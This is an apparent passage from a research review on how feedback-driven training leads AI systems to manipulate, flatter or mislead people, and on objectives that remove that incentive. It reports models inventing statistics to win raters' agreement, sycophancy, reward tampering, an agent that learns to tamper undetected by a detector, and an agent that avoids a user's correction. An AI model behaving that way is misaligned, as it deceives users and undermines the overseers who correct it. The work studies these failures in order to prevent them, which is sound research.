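The filter had a different problem in therapy talk and politics. There the judge identified and removed most of the harmful conversations. The chatbot trained only on borderline cases that the judge rated harmless, but it still learned to produce clearly harmful replies. This suggests that removing the worst examples may not be enough if the remaining ones all encourage the same behaviour.

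*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) concludes that safety training can reduce or worsen harmful behaviour under reinforcement learning, depending on how the training environment is designed.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

Williams and colleagues built the feedback to be exploitable, so their results show that training can produce manipulation but not how often it does in real products. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail, or for people who take up harmful habits to reliably enjoy them. They did not test the trained models on real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

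Another concern is that, in three of the four settings, the same small model that the researchers were training also simulated the users. The chatbot might have learned to please Llama rather than people. The therapy and politics results seem less vulnerable to this concern, since some people plausibly like to hear that their bad habits or opinions are fine. Williams and colleagues base their argument on this minority, and if 2% of users is enough, their simulation only has to be right about a few users.

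Model size is a smaller worry. The researchers repeated the experiment with three versions of Gemma 2, another family of models, and harmful behaviour increased significantly in all of them. The largest has 27 billion parameters, which makes it more than three times the size of the original model but still small for a commercial chatbot. The reward is a bigger difference from commercial training. Developers normally combine several reward signals, some of which penalise bad advice, whereas the experiment used only user ratings as the reward, apart from the safeguards.

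Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can't target a vulnerable rater. It can still learn tricks that work on most raters.

### Raters who accepted wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models better at convincing raters than at doing the task. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

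The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. The general one was trained on the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of arguments about passages like those in the task. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because their raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

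The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage, which they could consult, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know which model they were judging.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
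|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved of more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which adapts the original chart, reports that accuracy fell by 1.8 points in the general question-answering case. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time.

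The last column of the table includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it got wrong. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the task, and programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so a few careless raters do not explain the increase either.

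Wen and colleagues also found that both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, which a rater cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the raters' own tests even when it was wrong. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the rater's first test.

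Inventing statistics to win someone's agreement is manipulation by almost any definition. Hard-to-read code is a less clear case, because it may be a side effect of rewarding programs that pass easy tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

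### A dispute over the experiment

Wen and colleagues presented their training set-up as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and argue, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that it was not. All three accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll co-led the experiment with simulated users. But they doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training.

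Chandna and colleagues mainly object that the question-answering model rarely received enough of the passage to find the right answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut each one to a few hundred. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages and found that about 86–88% did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward arguments that sounded right without being able to check whether they were.

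Under these conditions, a model cannot learn to be more accurate, so it can raise its reward only by becoming more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. A developer who noticed this would probably treat it as a bug.

They then repeated the general question-answering experiment with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a prompt that asked it to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but took the full passages away again, accuracy fell to little better than guessing, but it did not decline as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but some of the original result may have depended on the older model or on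 other details.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They say that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts and that shortening them is common. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters do not have time to check a long document. The second point is somewhat persuasive, since raters often see only part of what they are judging. But Chandna and colleagues respond that the judges in the earlier work the team cites had other help working out the truth, and that the original paper did not mention the restriction.

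The critics tested only one of the three cases and did not repeat the study with human raters. The programming experiment also cut off the text of about a third of its problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. The finding that real people accepted more wrong answers therefore stands, but it applies to models trained by judges who could not check the facts. It is much weaker evidence about training in which the reward model has the information it needs and the task is within the model's abilities.

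### When human feedback increases sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes most earlier evidence on human feedback and sycophancy as observational. That evidence showed that some kinds of sycophancy became stronger after training, but it did not separate the effect of the reward from that of the training method. The paper defines sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with a false belief the user has stated or implied, and works out mathematically when training makes it more common.

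Suppose that, before this training, a model agrees with a user's false belief with probability p. Training raises the reward while keeping the model close to its original behaviour, and a number β measures how hard it pushes for reward. If training finds the best policy for this objective, the change in the probability of agreeing is:

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over the answers that agree with the user, m₀ is the same average over the answers that do not, and Z is the average over all answers. Sycophancy increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When β is small, this means agreeing answers get a higher reward on average.

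In an invented example, agreeing earns a reward of 1, correcting the user earns 0, and the model agrees 30% of the time before training. After training, it agrees 54% of the time with β = 1 and 90% with β = 3. A model that initially agrees only 1% of the time rises to about 3% with β = 1 and 17% with β = 3. Training therefore affects a model much less when it is confident in what it knows, although strong pressure can still change its behavior substantially.

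Sycophancy can start to rise under strong optimization even if corrections receive higher rewards than flattery on average. A few flattering answers might receive extremely high rewards, and those answers count for more as the optimization strength β grows. A developer who checks only average rewards could miss this.

If the people who compare answers prefer agreement, the reward model learns that preference. In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards were often higher for answers that agreed with the user than for those that didn't, and that this difference predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. Because they had deliberately added bias to some of the data, the experiments are better evidence for the proposed mechanism than for how biased ordinary raters are.

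### Feedback from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback (2025)* describes a trial on a live chat product. The researchers trained three versions of a model, placing no, moderate or heavy weight on earning "love" reactions, and randomly assigned users to one of them. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Users gave more "love" reactions to the versions trained with more weight on them.

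The researchers read the replies and found that the main change was in the model's personality, but the version with the heaviest weight had also started ending conversations unnecessarily. This is reward hacking but hardly manipulation, and it is much milder than what Williams and colleagues saw in their simulation. The number of love reactions also does not measure whether the new personality was good for the people who liked it.

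More worrying evidence comes from products whose users came to harm. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people towards very harmful acts occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. They think this training could have contributed. A few cases cannot establish this, because those platforms may also have attracted more vulnerable users or had weaker safeguards.

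The withdrawn GPT-4o update is better documented, because OpenAI published two explanations within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were supportive but insincere. In the second explanation, OpenAI wrote that the update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had seemed beneficial alone, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

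The user trial that helped persuade OpenAI to launch the update had a related weakness. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training, so a good result did not show that the answers had improved. The expert testers OpenAI overruled were a more independent check.

The testers were mostly concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not asked the testers to look for it. It was researching emotional reliance, but its pre-launch checks did not yet cover this. Its safety tests focused on malicious users, and it used its deception tests mainly to track progress, not to block a release.

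OpenAI promised to block launches over such problems even when user trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models before release, and announce even minor updates along with their known limitations. These changes address the failure fairly directly, though the two accounts could describe only the plans, not their results.

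The promised changes to training are harder to assess. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which should reduce the reward for empty flattery if users eventually tire of it or regret the decisions it encouraged. But, as with recommenders, this could also reward making users dependent on the product. OpenAI also planned to offer more personalisation and a choice of personalities, which would give users more control. However, Williams and colleagues warn that a system that adapts to each user's feedback can also learn which users it can exploit.

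## Can an objective ignore gains that come from changing people?

An objective can ignore these gains if it scores each action as though people had not changed in response. A recommender with such an objective still earns reward when a user clicks, but it gets no extra reward when the click comes from a change in taste that its earlier recommendations caused. Farquhar and colleagues call this a path-specific objective, because it counts only the reward that arrives by certain causal paths.

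The basic idea appeared earlier in a 2016 post, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which credits it to Chris Olah and tries to formalise it for an AI system whose reward comes from a computer program. The system maximises its reward but ignores any effect its actions have on the program's source code, so it has no incentive to rewrite the program. Farquhar and colleagues extended this to long sequences of decisions and compared several ways of estimating how the ignored part of the world would otherwise have behaved.

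### Delicate state

The method divides the state of the world into robust and delicate parts. Designers can write a sensible reward for robust state, such as the bandwidth that a video service uses. Delicate state, such as a person's political beliefs, is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence.

Farquhar and colleagues list several reasons why a reward might be hard to write. There may be no defensible ranking of political views, or it may be wrong for a company to impose one. Designers may have a ranking in mind but not trust themselves to describe it. The law may forbid the reward, as when software would profit by deliberately moving a share price. A penalty can also be unenforceable when the delicate part is the reward mechanism itself, because a system that rewrites the mechanism can delete the penalty.

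The method also needs the delicate part to be stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut under random fumbling or rough handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically despite competing influences. If so, removing the incentive to change those beliefs would do much to protect them.

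### How the score works

To score an action, designers go through five steps:

1. They divide the state into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. For a recommender, Z might be users' tastes.
2. They choose a default action, ā, for comparison, and assume a policy for the system's later actions.
3. They estimate how Z would have developed after the default action.
4. For each action a that the system could take, they work out the total reward if S responded to a but Z developed as it would have after ā.
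5. They train the system to choose the action with the highest score.

If U is the total reward, the ordinary objective and the path-specific one differ in a single term:

ordinary score of a = E[U(a, Z under a)]

path-specific score of a = E[U(a, Z under ā)]

The second formula evaluates every action using the same delicate state, Z, so no action can score better by changing Z. In the corresponding causal influence diagram, no path runs from the action through Z to the reward, so the graphical test rules out an instrumental control incentive over Z.

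Designers can estimate "Z under ā" in three ways:

- **Default policy.** They simulate how Z would develop if a trusted policy were in charge, such as one that recommends articles at random. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled option, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- **Assumed natural drift.** They write down a rule for how Z tends to change, for example that people grow slightly fonder of their favourite topic.
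- **Fixed state.** They hold Z at a recorded value. This works best if Z would have changed little anyway.

Whichever they choose, the estimate must not depend on the action they are scoring, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back.

### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can barge the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the short path. Barging does harm worth −11, but the designers have left this out of the reward.

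An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a reward of 10. After the hidden penalty, the outcome is worth −1.

The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and holds it fixed when scoring its options. The short path earns nothing, even if the agent barges, because the agent scores it as if the person were still there. The long path earns 1, so the agent takes it.

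| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average after hidden penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long path unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row sometimes barges by accident. It then takes the short path, because the person is now in the river and the score starts from there. Farquhar and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the agent adapts to changes it did not set out to cause. But it also means the agent has no reason to help the person out of the water. Similarly, a recommender that got someone hooked by accident would have no reason to undo the damage and would go on serving their new taste.

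In this example, the designers could have added a penalty for barging. The method is meant for cases where they cannot say what the penalty should be.

### The two-step recommender again

In the invented recommender example, narrow content pays because seeing it once raises the probability that the user clicks it from 0.4 to 0.9. Holding the user's taste fixed keeps that probability at 0.4:

| First item | Second item | Ordinary score | Score with taste held fixed |
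|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Varied | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Varied | Narrow | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Narrow | Varied | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Narrow | Narrow | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The recommender now shows varied content twice and scores 1.0, because starting with narrow content would score at most 0.9. A longer horizon no longer favours changing the user, since over ten steps narrow content scores 4.0 and varied content scores 5.0.

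The recommender can still respond to changes it did not cause. Suppose the designers expect the user to grow fonder of narrow content whatever the recommender shows, so that the user would click it with probability 0.6 at the second step. The best plan is then to show varied content first and narrow content second, which scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Starting with narrow content would score 1.0, because the recommender gets no credit for speeding up the change.

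### Testing the method on simulated users

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). A group of small neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of simulated user. Users became more interested in whatever they were shown, and those who got good recommendations used the platform more often. Each network learned only to predict the next click, but every ten steps, copies of the best-performing networks replaced the worst ones.

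This selection step can reward influence even if the networks' own training does not. A network that has made its users more predictable will score well later, so it is more likely to be copied. Krueger and colleagues found that users' interests changed faster and further with selection than without it. The extra change appeared only with networks that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests less accurate networks could not exploit the incentive.

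Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to change users by moving each network to a different copy of the simulated platform at every step. If a network changed its users, another network would get the benefit. This mostly worked in their two simpler tests but not in the recommender simulation. Farquhar and colleagues see this as a restricted form of the default-policy method, with two faults. The networks eventually return to the same copies, so the incentive is weakened but not removed, and the copies become less alike over time, so they stop being a fair comparison.

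Farquhar and colleagues instead changed the score used for selection. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the platform as robust, reasoning that a platform may fairly win loyalty by giving good service. They then scored each network as if users' interests had followed one of the three baselines. Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in users' interests, and the default-policy version reduced it slightly more than the others. Accuracy was comparable, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Moving the networks around reduced drift at first but later made the networks more accurate, and drift ended up higher.

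Some drift remained under every method, even a policy that chose articles at random. This is because the simulation makes users fonder of whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics. The result supports the fairly narrow claim that a path-specific objective can remove the part of the drift that comes from the incentive. The simulation can't show how much of the drift on a real platform comes from the incentive.

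### Frozen and counterfactual rewards

The simplest version of the idea is to freeze a model of what the user likes. In *Agent Incentives*, the recommender earns reward for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, rather than for real clicks. Changing the user's opinions cannot change the prediction, so the recommender gains nothing by it. It still has an incentive to find content that the user would want, because that raises predicted clicks.

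The model must predict what the original user would have clicked. If its training data came from people whose opinions had already shifted after reading earlier posts, its predictions will include the effect of that influence. One remedy is to train the model on posts that users saw one at a time. The reward models behind many chatbots have the same weakness if flattery swayed the original raters.

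*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to a system that can change its own reward function. In its example, an agent in a small grid world should collect diamonds but is initially rewarded for rocks by mistake. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also reach the reward settings and change them itself. An ordinary agent sets them to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

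An agent that judges every plan by its current reward function has no reason to do this. But it may have a reason to avoid the user, which would weaken human oversight. If it foresees that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, the correction is a loss by its current reward function, so it keeps away from the user and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues prevent this by having the agent plan as if its reward function would never change. It then has no reason to seek out or avoid the correction, and in the example it ends up collecting diamonds.

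A counterfactual reward lets a system learn what people want without gaining from influencing them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives the example of a system told to maximise whatever reward people would have written down and put in an envelope in an hour's time if they had never turned the system on. The system cannot influence what they would have written, though it may have to work it out. In the grid world, the agent considers what would have happened under a safe policy that goes straight to the user and stays there. It predicts that the user would then have corrected the reward, so it collects diamonds.

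This removes the incentive to change what people want, but the system still has an incentive to learn what they want. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system might forcefully interrogate a user about their preferences. The system might also ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the safe policy.

Both methods are easier to justify for a reward program than for a person. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. But people's tastes affect many other things, including how often they visit a platform. A recommender with a frozen model of its users' clicks could therefore still gain by changing their tastes, if the change made them visit more often and so raised the total number of predicted clicks. A full path-specific objective would remove this gain by holding users' tastes fixed when estimating their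 visits as well as their clicks.

### Asking about an action the system did not take

Decoupled approval applies the idea while people are giving feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. The supervisor's approval makes the second action more or less likely, and the action that was carried out gets no credit for it.

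For example, suppose a supervisor would honestly rate a helpful action 0.6 and a charming one 0.4, but being charmed adds 0.5 to whatever rating they give next. In ordinary training, charm scores 0.9 and help 0.6, so the system learns to charm. With decoupling, if the system charms the supervisor half the time, the charm adds an average of 0.25 to the ratings of both actions. Help now scores 0.85 and charm 0.65, so the system learns to help. Uesato and colleagues prove that the effect cancels out whenever tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount.

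They tested this in simulated 3D rooms where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, and the agent could corrupt it by pushing them. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, policy gradients and Q-learning:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
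| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The lowest rate, 6%, is the same as for an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so the remaining cases were probably accidents. But most of the improvement over ordinary reward came when the researchers switched to approval and had the agent maximise it one step at a time, before they added decoupling.

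The detector caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Uesato and colleagues think their assumption about ratings is too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises only its own ratings, as a sales pitch might. Suppose charm adds 0.5 to the supervisor's rating only when the supervisor is asked about charm. If the system charms half the time, charm averages 0.65, more than help's 0.6. If it charms one time in ten, charm averages 0.45, below help. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the method may still work as long as such actions are rare.

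Chatbots raise a more basic difficulty, because an answer can influence raters as they read it, whereas a supervisor can often judge a physical action before anyone carries it out. Rating an answer before the chatbot sends it may protect the user, but not the rater. The experiments also used a computed approval signal, and most agents trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate individually. Methods that need less feedback might help, but people may also find it harder to judge actions whose results they never see.

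### Penalising the change instead

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) keep the ordinary reward but add a penalty for moving users' preferences away from baselines they define as safe. They first train a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then compare the predicted preferences with two baselines: users' initial preferences, and the "natural preferences" users would have developed with a recommender that chose at random.

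The recommender's reward has three parts: how much the chosen items engage the user now, how well those items would have suited the user's initial preferences, and how well they would have suited the natural ones. In a simulation with equal weight on each part, the totals were:

| Recommender | Engagement | Fit with initial preferences | Fit with natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises one step at a time | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
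| Optimises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Optimises all three parts long-term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalised recommender kept preferences much closer to both baselines. Engagement was about 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-term recommender, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. A company might not accept a loss of that size, but the figure depends on a simulation that the researchers designed to reward manipulation.

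Without a penalty, the long-term recommender gains engagement by changing people, so the penalty has to outweigh that gain. In the invented two-step example, suppose a recommender's score is its real clicks plus w times the clicks the original user would have given. Narrow content then scores 1.3 + 0.8w and varied content scores 1.0 + 1.0w, so varied content wins only if w is above 1.5. Over ten steps, w has to be above 3.5. A path-specific objective needs no such weight because it never counts the gain from changing people.

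A penalty also gives a system an incentive to keep people close to the baseline, so it might resist changes that come from good arguments or new experiences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they would not want a system that actively tried to keep preferences static. A path-specific objective instead makes the system indifferent to such changes. But indifference does nothing to prevent harmful drift that happens as a side effect, whereas a penalty can discourage harmful drift whatever its cause.

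### What designers would need to know

All these methods rely on designers correctly separating delicate state from robust state. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that removing an incentive over one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. For example, designers might hold users' political opinions fixed but overlook which news sources users trust. A recommender could then learn to change which sources users trust, which would probably change their opinions too. Designers also have to measure the delicate state at least partly, which is hard for beliefs.

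Designers then have to estimate the path-specific effect, which nobody can observe. Farquhar and colleagues show that, beyond a single step, experiments cannot in general establish it. Suppose a recommendation brings a user back more often, and the extra visits both earn clicks and change the user's tastes. The score should count only the clicks those visits would have earned if the user's tastes had not changed. Randomising feeds cannot produce a group of real users who make the extra visits but keep the tastes they would have had without them. Designers can calculate the effect in a simulation, but any errors in the simulation then carry over into the objective.

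Carroll and colleagues' results give some idea of the risk. When they trained recommenders using their learned model of users, the model estimated the unpenalised long-term recommender's total score at 7.17, while its true score was 3.36. For the penalised recommender, the estimate was 15.15 and the true score 15.52. The model still ranked the two correctly, but it greatly overestimated the score of the recommender that changed people most. The users were simulated, and the researchers already knew how they chose items. Real users would presumably be harder to predict.

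Choosing a baseline is a moral question as well as a technical one, because a random feed may not fairly represent who someone would otherwise have become.

It is also unclear how to apply the method to a chatbot that learns from ratings. A recommender can often serve a user's existing tastes without changing them, but a chatbot usually has to change what someone believes to help them. Holding all the rater's beliefs fixed would therefore remove the reward for correct answers. Designers could instead protect something narrower, such as a user's mood or emotional dependence on the chatbot, and let beliefs about the subject of the question change. That might remove the reward for guilt trips and for encouraging dependence, but a chatbot would still gain by inventing convincing evidence.

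## Which preferences should count when the system can change them?

An objective meant to serve a person's preferences has to specify whether to count those the person held before the system influenced them, those they hold at each moment, or those they end up with. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food.

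The assistant may have caused this change. If its training rewarded Alice's future satisfaction, it could have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up content and approves of what the assistant did, but at the start she might have been horrified by it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that an objective that only measures whether people get what they say they want cannot distinguish this kind of influence from real help.

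### Assistance games

Stuart Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that it should learn about them from human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game:

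1. Chance fixes the starting state of the world and a number or set of numbers, θ, that describes the person's preferences. The person knows θ. The robot knows only how likely each value is.
2. At each turn, both players see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did.
3. Both earn the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.
4. The world moves to a new state, which depends on the old one and the two actions. θ stays the same.

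In one of their examples, the players make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A person working alone would make two paperclips. If the robot assumed the person was choosing this way, it would conclude only that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. The person does better by making one of each, which signals that they value the two about equally. The person's two items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

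The robot cannot change what the person wants, because its actions do not affect θ. It gets no reward for approval itself, which is only evidence about θ. It also cannot deceive the person about the state of the world, because both of them see it. This protection against manipulation depends partly on the assumption that both see the same state, but real assistants often know things that their users do not.

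The framework also supports human oversight. Russell reports that a robot uncertain about a person's preferences never expects to lose by letting the person switch it off.

These results depend on fixed preferences. Suppose θ is 0.5, so that the robot's best choice is 50 of each item, worth 50. Now suppose the robot can first turn the person into someone who cares only about paperclips. Making 90 paperclips is then worth 90 by the new preferences but only 45 by the original ones. A robot that scores itself by the new preferences therefore raises its score from 50 to 90 by changing the person's preferences. Scoring by the original preferences removes this gain, but the robot would then ignore a person who had changed their mind for good reasons. A robot that could change preferences might also make people content to leave it switched on.

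Russell lists changeable preferences among the important open problems. Later research has made assistance games much larger. *AssistanceZero* (2025) allows for about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sets of preferences, while several earlier studies used around ten or fewer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives the person's private state a separate value in each round and scores the round by that value. This scoring would reward an assistant for affecting the next round's value if it could.

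### A model in which preferences change

Carroll and colleagues let the system's actions change the person as well as the world. In their model, θ is the person's "cognitive state", which covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The probability of the next situation is

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

where s is the state of the world, a is the system's action, and the primes mark the values at the next step.

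In the model, each cognitive state has its own reward function, which can also score actions taken while the person is in another state. Someone can therefore object now to how a system would treat them later, even if they would enjoy it by then. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under the reward functions of all the cognitive states the system could bring about.

Their main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can leave him alone or show him some. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, while leaving him alone returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob scores a step at 10 if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. Bob the conspiracy theorist scores being left alone at −100 and being shown the theories at 100.

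Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what the system should maximise. Over three steps, their numbers give these totals:

| Definition | Preferences that count | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those Bob would have had without the system | 30 | −300 |
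| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct, here the original Bob's | 30 | −300 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, provided the system does not alter how they develop | 30 | Ruled out |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, counting only the next step | 10 | −100 |
| ParetoUD | Those of every Bob the system could produce, none of whom may prefer inaction to the plan | Allowed | Ruled out |

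Only real-time and final reward favour turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The real-time total is −100 + 100 + 100, because the original Bob objects at the first step and the new Bob approves of the other two.

Carroll and colleagues show that the same numbers also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She does not want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Any formula, including any of the other six, that protects Bob by counting his original preferences also leaves Diana on the couch.

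A fuller description of the two cases might distinguish them. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers could learn everything relevant from people and include it in the reward functions. A designer could also choose by hand whose preferences count, favouring the original Bob and the energised Diana. That works for two toy examples but not for a general assistant or a social media feed, which may influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once.

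### Earlier preferences

One reason to score a system by the preferences a person starts with is that a system shouldn't be able to win approval by changing what the person wants. This approach suits Alice if her first request was a deliberate commitment.

The main objection is lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system does best by keeping him one. If he later returns to his original outlook, it does best by making him a conspiracy theorist again, against his current wishes. Asking him regularly what he wants may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same. On a larger scale, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems tied to people's historical preferences will fit a changing society less and less well.

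A system that acts on people's initial preferences can also end up changing those people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but does nothing about it. By his initial preferences, the best plan is to push him into poetry and keep him there. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it and scores every further step at −10. This change in his preferences is only a side effect of the plan, so making the system ignore any gains from the change would not prevent it.

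Carroll and colleagues consider this outcome undesirable. Derek's case is less clear-cut than Bob's, because Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway.

### Current and later preferences

The best reason to let people's final preferences decide is that people often understand a choice better afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary learning from human feedback resembles this approach, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. But a system that can change people can then change the preferences used to judge it. With final reward, a single step is enough to favour manipulating Bob, because showing him conspiracies scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10.

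The same difficulty arises with nudges. Carroll and colleagues report that Paul and Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if people later judge that it left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and suggests that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it.

Real-time reward scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, which seems fair, but it adds up scores from different versions of the person as if they used the same scale. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the original person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed person scores them at 25 and 20, so both prefer inaction. Over three steps, though, constant inaction earns 15, while influencing the person twice before stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore influences the person,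 which neither version wants, because the changed version scores both options higher.

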